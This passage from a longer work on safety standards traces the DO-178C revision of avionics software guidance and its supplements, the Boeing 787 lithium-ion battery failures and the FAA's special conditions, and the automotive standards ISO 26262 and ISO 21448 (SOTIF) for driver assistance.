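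Industry had not waited for a new standard. In September 2005 the Aircraft Electronics Association (AEA) reported an FAA survey in which 69 per cent of respondents said they were using object-oriented languages. That figure may overstate the problem, because a programmer can use such a language and avoid the features that worried regulators. It still suggests that many companies needed guidance before a standard provided it.

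### Revising without raising the bar

RTCA and EUROCAE set up an ad hoc committee, which compiled a spreadsheet of issues and recommended an update. Frédéric Pothon, a French consultant who helped lead the later work on software tools, writes in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012) that the committee wanted the new documents to address emerging technologies, be able to change with them, and gather the scattered papers into one text that had gone through a consensus process.

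In December 2004 the two organisations approved a joint committee, called SC-205 in the United States and WG-71 in Europe. Its terms of reference required it to revise DO-178B and DO-248B, write guidance for specific technologies, consider every item on the spreadsheet, and record the reason for each existing objective. The objectives were to remain independent of technology. The committee was to do all this "without raising the bar", meaning without making compliance harder, because its sponsors thought DO-178B had struck the right balance between effort and confidence.

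One of the committee's directives was to "strive to minimize changes to the existing text". Michael Holloway of NASA objected on the committee's email forum in April 2005, about a month after its first meeting. Holloway argued that standards elsewhere were moving from prescribing processes to setting goals and having developers argue that their systems were safe. DO-178B was mostly prescriptive, and a committee that minimized changes would keep it that way. Martyn Thomas of the British software firm Praxis agreed that August. Thomas thought the link between a development process and the properties of the finished system was too weak to justify confidence in safety, and wanted certification to be based on mathematical reasoning about those properties.

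Brosgol and Comar describe the choice as one between major and minor surgery. Major surgery would have removed the prescriptive content from the core and left specific methods to supplements. Minor surgery meant correcting the core and using supplements only where a new technology needed different treatment. The committee chose minor surgery. Supporters of this option said DO-178B worked, since no one had died in commercial aviation because of software certified to Level A. They also said experience with goal-based standards was mixed, and that developers and regulators would have to learn a new way of thinking.

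The safety record was a good reason to keep the existing methods for the kinds of program it was mostly based on. It was weaker evidence that those methods would work for object-oriented programs or automatically generated code, because it included less of either. The record also couldn't show whether all 66 objectives had helped.

Holloway's side did win a change of wording. After what Pothon calls many procedural discussions, the committee replaced the instruction to minimize changes with one to make the changes needed to reflect current practice, address emerging trends and allow for later change. But the new directive also required backward compatibility with DO-178B, and the decision to make only minor revisions stood. In *Explicate '78*, a later analysis for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) judge that the committee's instructions made DO-178C an update and ruled out a substantial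 revision.

### Three years late

The committee planned to finish in 2008. Cofer (2012), an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, gives the later target dates as 2010 and then 2011 in the talk *DO-178C*. The committee completed its work in November 2011, and RTCA approved the documents in December. The revision lag was 13 years, counted from the 1998 workshop where people complained that DO-178B left too little room for innovation. Applicants waited about two more years before they could rely on the new documents, which regulators formally recognised in 2013.

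The participants' accounts point to several reasons for the delay. Anyone could join the committee, and about 110 people took part regularly in 2009, with more than 200 at some full meetings. The committee needed near-unanimous agreement to accept a text. Cofer describes the working test as "I can live with it", but a small group of determined objectors could still hold up a text. The full committee met only twice a year, so an unresolved dispute could wait six months.

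The work also went beyond revising one document and eventually produced seven. The committee first hoped to merge DO-178 with DO-278, the equivalent for ground-based air traffic systems, but RTCA and EUROCAE rejected the idea, partly because companies with projects under way feared side effects. The committee therefore had to revise DO-278 separately and keep the two consistent.

Adams, a journalist who had covered aviation software standards for more than a decade, reports complaints that companies selling software tools had too much influence, especially over the guidance on model-based development. One participant "did not see FAA exercise a lot of control". These are the views of a few unnamed people, and another observer considered such manoeuvring normal. But the difficulty was real, because the people who understood a new tool best often worked for the company that sold it. FAA officials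 told Adams that they knew of the concerns about the model-based guidance and would treat all applicants equally.

### A stable core and its supplements

DO-178C keeps the structure of DO-178B, and many of its changes are small. For example, under DO-178B, developers were to ensure that breaches of the barriers between separate programs on one computer "are prevented or isolated". Readers could take this to mean that some breaches were acceptable, so the committee deleted "or isolated".

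Even modest changes could have unexpected effects. The committee stopped requiring Level D developers to supply source code as evidence, to make it easier to use bought-in software. But they still had to be able to regenerate the program from their archives, which is hard without source code. The committee had already approved the core text when it discussed the problem, so it added an explanation to DO-248C, the new edition of the clarifications.

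The new technologies went into separate documents.

| Document | Subject | Difficulty under DO-178B | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Software tools | Developers had to apply rules for airborne software to tools on office computers | Separate objectives for tools, at five levels of rigour |
| DO-331 | Model-based development | One model could serve as both requirement and design | Requirements outside the model, and rules for simulation |
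| DO-332 | Object-oriented programs | Covering a call did not mean testing everything it might run | Checks that one class can safely stand in for another |
| DO-333 | Formal methods | Developers had to justify proof as an alternative method | Objectives that proof can meet directly |

DO-331, DO-332 and DO-333 are supplements that follow the section numbering of the core document. Under each heading, a supplement either leaves the core text unchanged or replaces it, and any extra sections come at the end. A developer who uses one of the technologies they cover must identify the relevant supplement at the planning stage, and can combine supplements if a project uses several. DO-330 is a standalone document, so that makers of ground systems, cars or medical devices can also adopt it.

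With model-based development, engineers draw a diagram, or model, of what the software should do, and a tool can turn it into code. This saves work, but if the model is the only statement of the requirements, a mistake in it will also appear in the code, and testing the code against the model won't reveal it. Lionne (2011), in *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement*, explains that engineers should therefore develop a model from a complete set of requirements outside it. They must base their simulations on those requirements and look for functions in the model that no requirement calls for. Simulation can contribute to some of the testing objectives, but it can't show that the software works with the real hardware.

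DO-330 covers software tools. DO-178B divided these into development tools, which could introduce an error, and verification tools, which could only fail to detect one. Development tools had to meet the same objectives as airborne software, even where those objectives made little sense for a tool. For example, running out of memory has quite different consequences on an engineer's desk than in flight.

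The new rules also consider what other work the tool replaces. A proof tool used only to check source code needs the lowest level of qualification. If the developer also relies on the proof to reduce testing with abnormal inputs, the tool needs a higher level for software at levels A and B. Pothon explains that verification works as a series of filters, so a developer who removes one depends more on those that remain.

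In principle, a later committee can add a supplement without revising the core standard. Regulators have not always relied on supplements. For multicore processors, LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* directs developers to the regulators' own guidance, A(M)C 20-193. None of the three supplements covers machine learning.

### One call and four methods

In object-oriented programs, a measure of test coverage can lose its meaning while developers continue to report full coverage. Suppose a program has a general class for altitude sensors and four subclasses, one for each sensor model, each with its own method for returning the altitude. A single line in the autopilot calls the current sensor's method, so it may run any of the four.

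An engineer tests the autopilot with the first sensor. The line has run, so it counts as covered. It contains no decision, so decision coverage and MC/DC require nothing more. Separate tests of the sensor code run the other three methods, so the report for the whole program reaches 100 per cent even though nobody has run the autopilot with any of the other three sensors.

Suppose the fourth method returns the altitude in metres, but the autopilot uses feet. The method passes its tests because the same programmer wrote them in metres. In an aircraft with that sensor, the autopilot would treat an altitude of 10,000 feet as 3,048 feet.

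Older code would have exposed the omission, because a programmer would have written the choice as a chain of "if" statements with a separate call for each sensor. Even statement coverage would then have required four tests. The object-oriented version makes the same choice at run time, so the autopilot's source code has no branch for the coverage tool to count.

At levels A to C, DO-178B also required tests to cover the "control coupling" between components. A strict assessor could have taken this to include all four combinations. But developers found the term obscure enough to need an entry in DO-248, and the committee later added an example to it.

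DO-332 adds a check called local type consistency. It is based on a principle, named after the computer scientist Barbara Liskov, that whatever can be proved about objects of a class should also be true of objects of its subclasses. If a class returns altitude in feet, every subclass must too. The check is local because it applies only where the program actually substitutes one class for another.

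The draft that Brosgol and Comar describe gives developers three ways to do this. They can prove mathematically that the substitution is safe. They can run the parent class's tests on every subclass that may replace it. Or they can use what the draft calls pessimistic testing, which means testing, for each call in the program, every method that the call might reach.

Pessimistic testing takes only four tests for the autopilot's single call, but it would take 120 for a program with 30 such calls. If the general sensor class has 10 tests, running them on all four subclasses takes 40 tests, however many calls there are. This catches the sensor that reports metres, provided that at least one test compares its answer with a known altitude in feet. The method therefore depends on how good the parent class's tests are, which gives developers a reason to specify exactly how the parent class should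 behave.

The supplement also covers problems that are common in object-oriented programs. Many of these programs request memory while they run, so developers must show that the memory can't run out or break up into unusable fragments, and that each request finishes within a fixed time limit.

### When proof can replace a test

Formal analysis uses mathematics to show that a property of a program holds for every input within stated assumptions, whereas a test shows only what the program does with particular inputs. DO-178B allowed formal analysis as an alternative method, but the developer had to persuade the regulator that it served the same purpose as the usual method. DO-333 sets objectives for formal analysis, so developers and regulators know in advance what evidence to expect.

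The first condition is that the method must be sound, meaning that it never classifies a property as true when the property might be false. Sometimes failing to prove a true property is only an inconvenience. Developers must also write their requirements in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, and justify every assumption. If a proof assumes that a sensor never reports more than 60,000 feet, and the real sensor can, the proof doesn't cover how the software behaves when that happens.

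Cofer describes work on software that manages the windows on cockpit displays. Engineers translated the English requirements into logic, and independent reviewers checked the translations. A tool called a model checker then determined whether the design satisfied the translated requirements. One of the software's five parts had about 1.5 × 10³⁷ possible states. A computer examining a billion states a second would need tens of billions of times the age of the universe to check them one by one. Model checkers can avoid this by using logical formulas to represent huge sets of states. The engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors.

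This is good evidence that formal analysis finds mistakes that testing could miss, but weaker evidence that proof can replace testing, because the engineers also ran conventional tests on the finished code.

Replacing tests is harder than it looks because structural coverage serves several purposes. Rushby gives the example of MC/DC, whose obvious purpose is thorough testing. It also requires engineers to write tests from the requirements and reach every branch of the code with them, so the requirements have to be about as detailed as the code. If no such test can reach some piece of code, that code may be there by mistake. A developer who replaced MC/DC with another form of thorough testing could lose both benefits without noticing.

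The formal methods group had to account for them. According to Cofer, developers who want proof to replace unit tests and structural coverage must show that:

- the analysis covers each requirement completely;
- the set of requirements is itself complete;
- the analysis would detect unexpected flows of data between parts of the program;
- the analysis would detect code that can never run, or that should not run in this aircraft.

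A proof about source code cannot rule out a faulty chip or an error in the compiler, the tool that translates the source into instructions for the processor. Developers who rely on such a proof must therefore show that the translation preserves the proven property, and must still test the software on the target computer.

### The missing reasons

The committee would have found all this easier if it had known why each objective was in DO-178B, and its terms of reference required it to find out. Pothon says that members meant to write the rationale early, when it could have helped settle arguments over the core text, but finished it too late. It appeared in DO-248C, where it can still help people understand the standard.

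This is a fair criticism, though the committee may not have been able to do much better. Holloway and Graydon report that members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but seldom agreed on why. They agreed even less on why an objective applied at one level and not another, and some of the disagreements were intense. Because the committee needed near-unanimity, finishing the rationale first could have delayed everything else. But members who want to keep an objective for different reasons can agree on the old text, then disagree once a new technology satisfies only one of those reasons.

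After DO-178C was finished, the FAA paid NASA to reconstruct the standard's argument. Holloway and Patrick Graydon worked through it level by level and set out what each objective contributes to the conclusion that the software is acceptably safe. In many places, neither the standard nor its supporting documents explained how the evidence supported the conclusion. Holloway and Graydon wanted to speculate as little as possible, so in those places they restated the link without giving a reason for it. Holloway had earlier criticized the committee's approach, but FAA staff and outside engineers reviewed the reconstruction, and no one who saw it in public forums strongly doubted that it was faithful to the text.

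The reconstruction shows that DO-178C depends heavily on work outside it. Meeting its objectives shows that software is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements specify. Correct software is safe only if the requirements include everything that safety demands. A separate process has to ensure this, and it can do so only if developers report their derived requirements to the people running it. In the 1999 survey, only 9 per cent of respondents handled derived requirements as DO-178B specified, though practice may have improved since then.

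Rushby nevertheless defended the results, noting in 2011 that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made possible the ground-proximity warning systems that largely stopped disoriented pilots from flying sound aircraft into the ground, which had been one of the main causes of fatal accidents. Rushby thought the slow, consensus-based process suited an industry whose aircraft resemble one another and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart.

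Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, so the crashes are consistent with the claim that DO-178 produces correct software. They also show that correct software gives little protection when its specification is dangerous.

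It is also hard to credit DO-178B alone for the good record before then. Rushby mentions the industry's careful accident investigations, its experienced suppliers, the close involvement of aircraft makers and the engineers inside companies who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. In the 1999 survey, only 37 per cent of respondents whose systems had suffered no software-related errors said DO-178B had made a major contribution to that result.

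Rushby's doubts mostly concern change. Software methods develop much faster than aircraft do, and developers can't easily show that a new method meets the intent of an objective if nobody has recorded that intent. Rushby also asks why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer. A Level A program may fail far less often than a Level C program, but the extra objectives don't address failure rates.

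As one possible answer, the statistician Bev Littlewood and others proposed estimating the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. More thorough checking should raise that chance. If the chance that the program is imperfect is one in 10,000, the chance that it fails when needed is at most one in 10,000. This explains how checking could relate to failure rates, but someone still has to justify the estimate, and DO-178C gives no figures for doing so.

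Holloway and Graydon concluded that a different set of objectives, based on an explicit safety argument, was probably feasible. By 2018 the FAA was working on a short list of "overarching properties" that could become an optional alternative to DO-178C.

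## Lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787

The FAA moved much faster on lithium-ion batteries than on aircraft software. In September 2004, Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use them on the 787, a new long-haul airliner. By October 2007, almost four years before the first delivery, the FAA had found its battery rules inadequate and published new requirements. Even so, two of the batteries failed within ten days of each other in January 2013, and authorities around the world grounded the 787.

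### A legal test for novelty

Under US aviation regulation 14 CFR 21.16, the FAA writes special conditions when it finds that its rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards for an aircraft because of a novel or unusual design feature. The special conditions must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. ISO and IEC committees have no comparable test for whether a feature needs special treatment. A new feature doesn't qualify if the existing rules cover it well, and if a rule about an ordinary feature is weak, the FAA has to change the general rules instead.

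The general battery rules dated from 1965 or earlier, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the 787. The FAA had added to them in 1977 and 1978, after wider use of nickel-cadmium batteries in small aircraft led to more fires. For lithium-ion batteries, the FAA acted on something closer to a presumptive anomaly. There was little experience of using them in airliners, but makers of mobile phones and electric vehicles had reported problems with overcharging, over-discharging and flammable components.

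*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Boston failure, describes how the battery worked. Each of its eight cells contained rolls of coated copper and aluminium foil, with thin plastic separators between the layers and a flammable liquid around them. If a separator fails, the layers touch and current flows between them, heating the cell. Once the cell is hot enough, chemical reactions inside it can produce heat faster than the heat escapes. This process, called thermal runaway, can make the cell vent smoke and burning liquid. The cells sat close together in one box, so heat from one could trigger thermal runaway in the next.

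### What the new conditions required

The FAA wrote nine conditions for the batteries. The second required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Its literal wording covers the 2013 battery failures. The sixth mentioned the heat from a short circuit in an individual cell.

But the FAA's explanation discussed thermal runaway mainly as a result of overcharging, and Boeing and the FAA read the second condition the same way. Officials from both testified at a hearing in April 2013 that they had believed only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014). The FAA had approved Boeing's certification plan in January 2007, three months before it published the draft conditions for comment. The plan included no test of a short circuit inside a cell.

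The FAA discussed comments from only the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. The union wanted stronger protection against fumes in the cabin and a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that the conditions already dealt with these dangers, and it left them unchanged.

Nobody from the battery industry seems to have taken part. At a June 2013 hearing, Margaret Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said the agency should have sent the draft to lithium-ion experts outside aviation (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Lessons Learned From the Boeing 787 Incidents*, 2013). Those experts could have helped. The NTSB points out that by 2000, researchers working on car batteries for the US Department of Energy had found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, which could then spread from cell to cell.

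The FAA had noticed the gap in its rules and written a requirement broad enough to cover it. The more serious mistakes came when Boeing and its suppliers had to show that the battery met the requirement.

### One nail and 14,000 industrial cells

Boeing's safety assessment treated a battery fire as catastrophic, so the usual limit of one in a billion flight hours applied. Smoke without fire was a lesser hazard, with a limit of one in 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and added protection against it. It assumed that an internal short circuit would make one cell vent smoke without spreading to other cells.

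The main evidence for this assumption was a test in November 2006 by GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery under a contract with Boeing's French supplier, Thales. Engineers drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery. The cell vented, and the neighbouring cells grew warmer but did not vent. The companies said they had run other nail tests but had no records to show the investigators.

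GS Yuasa had tested a preproduction battery at the temperature of a typical flight, although the battery was approved for use at up to 70°C. The battery case was not earthed, although it would be in the aircraft. After the 2013 failures, the NTSB and the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) repeated the experiment under different conditions.

| Test | Temperature | Case earthed? | Did runaway spread? |
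|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| NTSB | 11–14°C | Yes, by one wire | No |
| NTSB | 70°C | No | Yes, to every cell |
| JTSB | 30°C | No | No |
| JTSB | 30°C | Yes, with charger connected | Yes |
| JTSB | 70°C | Yes, with charger connected | Yes |

The table has only one trial per row, so it can't separate the contributions of heat and earthing. But it shows that GS Yuasa's result, though correct for its test conditions, did not hold for others the battery could encounter in service.

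Boeing also had to estimate how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial equipment, and none had failed. Boeing used this record to derive a rate of about one venting per 10 million flight hours. If each cell had run for two years, together they would have run for about 245 million hours without a failure, enough to support that rate for an eight-cell battery with 95 per cent confidence. But the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the industrial cells' workload and surroundings with those on an aircraft, where, for example, the pressure changes on every flight.

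Boeing had also carried over an assumption from the older technology, setting the 70°C limit at the same level as for nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. Tests for the investigation showed that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at about 62°C.

### Two failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, just after its passengers and crew had left. A mechanic saw two small flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. The aircraft was less than three weeks old and had flown 169 hours. Firefighters took more than an hour and a half to control the fire, and one received a minor burn.

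On 16 January the main battery, which was the same model, failed on an All Nippon Airways flight from Yamaguchi to Tokyo, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order that grounded American 787s until their operators had modified the batteries, and other countries then grounded theirs.

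### Checking the prediction

At the time of the two failures, the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At Boeing's predicted rate, the expected number of ventings was:

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of them. The chance of none is e^−0.0052, or about 0.99481, and the chance of exactly one is 0.0052 times that. Whatever remains is the chance of two or more:

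1 − e^−0.0052 × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135

At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more ventings so early was about 1 in 74,000, and the chance of even one was about 1 in 190. Each 787 carried two of these batteries, so if the prediction applied to each battery separately, the expected number of ventings doubles and the chance of two or more rises to about 1 in 19,000.

A failure rate higher than Boeing's figure explained the events much better than bad luck did, even though rare coincidences happen and an airliner has many parts with predicted failure rates. If the true rate was one venting per 26,000 hours, the chance of two or more was about 59 per cent, some 44,000 times higher than under Boeing's figure. An engineer who had been 99.9 per cent sure of Boeing's figure, and had given the remaining 0.1 per cent to this higher rate, should have been about 98 per cent sure after the second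 failure that Boeing's figure was wrong. The rate of one per 26,000 hours is chosen to fit the events, but even one per 100,000 would make them about 7,000 times more likely than Boeing's figure does.

The failures may not have been independent. Both aircraft were based in Tokyo in winter, and the NTSB suspected that cold weather increased the risk. A shared cause would make two failures close together less surprising, but the prediction would still be wrong, because conditions on the aircraft would have mattered in a way that the industrial data had not captured.

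Two events are too few to establish the real rate, which could plausibly have been anywhere from one venting per 7,000 hours to one per 215,000. The calculation also cannot identify the cause. Investigators found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave debris and wrinkles inside cells, and that heavy current could heat a connection enough to melt a separator, but they never determined what caused the short circuit in Boston.

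### The standard that arrived five months later

The FAA had meanwhile asked RTCA for a standard on rechargeable lithium batteries. According to *Minimum Operation Performance Standard for Aircraft Batteries* (2008), RTCA's committee worked for two years and completed its final draft in February 2008. Boeing, Thales, GS Yuasa and the FAA had members on the committee. RTCA published the standard, DO-311, on 13 March, five months after the FAA published the special conditions.

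DO-311 was stricter than the special conditions in places. The special conditions allowed a failure that released hazardous amounts of gas if it happened less than about once in 10 million flight hours, whereas DO-311 required less than once in a billion, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Puts 787 Battery Through Safety Tests It Once Avoided* (2013). The FAA did not require Boeing to use DO-311, and Boeing chose not to. A company spokesman said the standard had come out after Boeing had completed its certification plans and begun testing. A senior Boeing engineer said some of DO-311's roughly 104 requirements went beyond the special conditions.

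Gilligan told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the FAA had not considered the differences substantial. Boeing had already supplied enough data to satisfy the original conditions, she said, and the FAA does not make companies retest an approved product unless new information suggests that it is unsafe.

This is a sensible policy for aircraft in service, since manufacturers could otherwise never finish certification. It is less convincing for the 787, which the FAA did not certify until August 2011. After a cell vented during a test in July 2009, GS Yuasa and Thales redesigned the battery and repeated its qualification tests, finishing in June 2010. DO-311 was by then more than two years old. The FAA adopted the standard in April 2011, four months before it approved the aircraft.

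The 2009 venting followed an earlier warning. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, the American company that made the charger. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. The FAA knew about both events, and the companies responded to them by adding protection against charging faults. Section 21.16 had required the FAA to consider whether its rules suited the new battery, but it did not require the agency to reconsider the approved tests as evidence accumulated.

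DO-311 might not have prevented the failures. Claims Journal reports that Richard Lukso, a former head of Securaplane, spent $6 million and several years at a new company without building a battery that could pass the standard's tests. Another manufacturer passed similar tests, but with a less volatile chemistry than Boeing's. These accounts suggest that the original 787 battery might have failed the tests, though neither company tested it.

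DO-311 did not cover every aspect of battery installation in an aircraft. After the Boston fire, the FAA worked with RTCA to add a test that forces a single cell into thermal runaway, which would have most directly checked Boeing's assumption about a single cell. The failure to apply DO-311 was a missed opportunity, but that untested assumption did more to put an unsafe battery on the aircraft.

### Repairs and replies

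Boeing redesigned the battery without knowing why the cells had short-circuited. It reduced the electrical stress on the cells, added insulation between them, and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The enclosure limits the damage even if every cell fails, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that had proved wrong. Boeing also tested the new system against DO-311. The FAA approved the changes on 19 April 2013, and 787s began returning to service that month.

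The NTSB attributed the Boston fire to the short circuit, Boeing's failure to design for its worst effects, and the FAA's failure to notice this during certification. The documents Boeing and the FAA had agreed on did not link each special condition to the relevant assumptions and tests, so a reviewer could not easily see that the second condition depended on one nail test. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers justify such assumptions explicitly, and that the FAA consult independent experts early, because manufacturers have to settle their designs years before certification ends.

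Boeing replied that its original testing was consistent with widely accepted industry standards of the time, as AviationPros' *NTSB* reports. That may be true of aviation, but the car-battery research was already several years old. Gilligan argued that the system had worked, because other safeguards and the pilots' training had brought the second aircraft down safely. A joint review by Boeing and the FAA in March 2014 found that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended safety level. That may be a fair judgment of the aircraft as a whole, but the original battery fell far short of its own target for smoke.

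The FAA accepted some of the criticism. Gilligan said the agency would look for experts beyond aviation and was considering periodic reviews by people not involved in a certification. RTCA took longer, and a revised edition of its *DO-311* is dated 19 December 2017, almost five years after the Boston fire.

The general battery rule changed even more slowly. Fifteen years after the FAA first found the rule inadequate for the 787's batteries, its *Special conditions* (2022) still replaced parts of it with standard wording for lithium batteries. This wording is broader than the 2007 version because it requires safe cell temperatures under all foreseeable operating conditions, while the earlier text referred to charging, discharging, and failures of the charging or monitoring system.

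## Driver assistance and ISO 21448 (SOTIF)

Boeing and the FAA could describe the 787's battery problem as a failure because the batteries broke. In the same years, carmakers were selling radar and camera systems that could cause a crash even when every part worked as designed. The industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covered only malfunctions.

ISO published that standard in November 2011 as an adaptation of IEC 61508 for cars. Developers begin by identifying hazardous events and setting a safety goal for each, such as preventing unintended braking. They then give each goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how serious the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could keep control.

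The standard defines a hazard as a source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". Its scope excludes the nominal performance of the electronics, meaning how well they work when nothing has gone wrong. According to BSI, Britain's national standards body, the underlying assumption is that this performance is already acceptably safe.

That was reasonable for anti-lock brakes. Engineers can model the physics of a skidding wheel well enough to show that the design is safe, and then concentrate on faults. A system that reacts to traffic also has to interpret what is around it.

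### A brake that works as designed

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) uses automatic emergency braking as an example. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead. The software brakes when an object is probably there, the car will probably hit it, and little time remains before impact. But a manhole cover or a drinks can may return an echo that looks like an obstacle. The radar measures the echo correctly and the software applies its thresholds correctly, but the car brakes hard on a clear road, and the driver behind may run into it.

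An engineer would find no fault in the braking system. With a higher threshold for detecting objects, it would brake for fewer cans, but it would also miss more real obstacles.

In ISO's example, an analysis under ISO 26262 identifies unwanted braking as a hazard, and the developers set a goal of avoiding unintended braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. At the rate these brakes build up force, the car would lose only about 3 km/h in that time, whereas a full intervention can slow it by 50 km/h. But the later steps of ISO 26262 deal with hardware failures and programming mistakes that could violate the goal, not with objects such as a can on the road.

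### Warnings before and after publication

Qi Van Eikema Hommes of the US transport department's Volpe Center reviewed a draft of ISO 26262 in mid-2011, before ISO published the final text. In *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, Van Eikema Hommes (2012) warned that a system can be unsafe even when no component fails, because the required function may itself be unsafe. Van Eikema Hommes also criticised the lack of guidance on safe interaction with the driver.

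Engineers from the supplier Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD made a more detailed case at a Munich conference in May 2012. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, argued that an assistance system has to predict what other road users will do. Its designers must therefore build in assumptions that will sometimes be false, because a system that brakes only when a collision is certain would brake too late. The paper called this weakness "fundamental and not avoidable", even with better sensors and more computing power. ISO 26262 used failure probabilities to account for incomplete knowledge of hardware, but it had no method for an incomplete model of traffic.

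A similar problem had arisen with airbags. Spanfelner and colleagues cited a court case about an airbag that recognised accidents by the car's acceleration, although other events can produce the same acceleration. Radar and cameras made such mistakes harder to avoid, because there is far more on a street for a system to misread.

This was a presumptive anomaly. The people who described it did not use accident statistics as evidence, and some of them worked for a company that sold the technology.

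### Part 14 or a separate standard

The ISO working group responsible for ISO 26262 took up the problem while preparing the standard's second edition. Automotive IQ's *SOTIF* traces the work to a sub-group within that revision, and published accounts don't name the person who proposed it. The group called its subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and first planned the text as Part 14 of ISO 26262. According to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, the subject was so broad and complex that it delayed the whole revision, and the group made it a separate document.

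Not everyone agreed. *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* recommended amending ISO 26262 itself. It argued that the task of driving is partly implicit, so engineers need more intermediate steps between the task and the technical requirements to check that nothing is missing. Others doubted that a new standard was necessary. Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, quotes Kurt Shuler of the chip-technology company Arteris, who remembered the decision as a "close vote". Riccardo Mariani of Intel supported a new document, saying, "We don't think ISO 26262 is enough."

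ISO (2022) later acknowledged that one could classify these weaknesses as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers, but said that they need different remedies. ISO 26262 treats the intended function as safe and deals with departures from it, so a developer can follow every step without asking whether the function itself is safe.

Mariani also mentioned the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but work on SOTIF had already begun by then. Griessnig and Schnellbach (2017), in *Development of the 2nd Edition of the ISO 26262*, cite a separate SOTIF draft dated February 2017.

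ISO published the result as ISO/PAS 21448 on 10 January 2019, a month after the second edition of ISO 26262. The fast route suited this case because the new text filled a gap in ISO 26262 and did not contradict it. ISO put a draft of the full standard to a 12-week vote in January 2021 and published ISO 21448 in June 2022. The revision lag, counted from Van Eikema Hommes's presentation, was seven years for the PAS and more than ten for the full standard.

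The scope of each text depends partly on the industry's levels of driving automation. At level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At level 2, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road. A level 3 system monitors the road itself but may prompt the user to take over. Level 4 systems need no human backup within set limits, such as a mapped district, and level 5 systems have no such limits.

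| Text | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011) | Malfunctions of vehicle electronics | How well the electronics perform when nothing malfunctions |
| ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | Hazards from the intended function and foreseeable misuse, mainly at levels 1 and 2 | Faults covered by ISO 26262; existing functions with well-trusted tests, such as airbags |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | The same kinds of hazard at levels 1 to 5, including after sale | The same faults and existing functions; cyberattacks; deliberate abuse |

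The 2019 text of ISO 21448 was intended for automation levels 1 and 2. Developers could apply it to higher levels, but were warned that they might need additional measures. The 2022 edition dropped that limit. This was a large step, because at levels 1 and 2 the driver is supposed to correct the system's mistakes. A car without a driver needs a broader safety case, which is the subject of UL 4600.

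### Insufficiencies, triggers and four areas

ISO 21448 attributes a hazard that arises without a fault to a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition, which is a circumstance on the road that exposes the insufficiency. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, which might omit an unusual road sign, or in the performance of the equipment, such as a camera with too short a range. With the emergency brake, the insufficiency is the system's limited ability to tell a can from a car, and the triggering condition is a can in the radar beam. Harm also requires a dangerous situation, such as a car following closely, and people who can't react in time.

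Developers sort driving scenarios into four areas.

| Area | Scenarios | Example for an emergency brake | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and safe | A stationary car on a dry road | Preserve or add to them |
| 2 | Known and unsafe | A manhole cover that sets off the brake | Change the function or restrict its use, then test again |
| 3 | Unknown and unsafe | A confusing object that no engineer has thought of | Search for them with analysis and varied testing |
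| 4 | Unknown and safe | An unlisted situation that the brake would handle well | Nothing |

Most of the work is discovering scenarios, which moves them from area 3 to area 2, and then fixing them, which moves them to area 1. In ISO's braking example, the developers limit how hard or how long the car can brake, so a false alarm does less damage. They then test the known triggers on a track, in simulation or on long drives, and eliminate all of them except a moving drinks can. They accept this one because they assume a can rarely moves in front of a car. That is probably right, but the example gives no data on how often it happens, and the 787's battery cells were also certified on an assumption that sounded reasonable.

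Drivers can also contribute to the danger. A driver who trusts a lane-keeping system may let go of the wheel and be unable to take over in time. In another of ISO's examples, the developers add a sensor that detects hands on the wheel and a warning for when there are none. During a long test drive, they find that only deliberate alterations to the steering wheel can fool the sensor. They classify such alterations as abuse, which is outside the document's scope, although a driver who makes them faces the same danger as one who stops paying attention.

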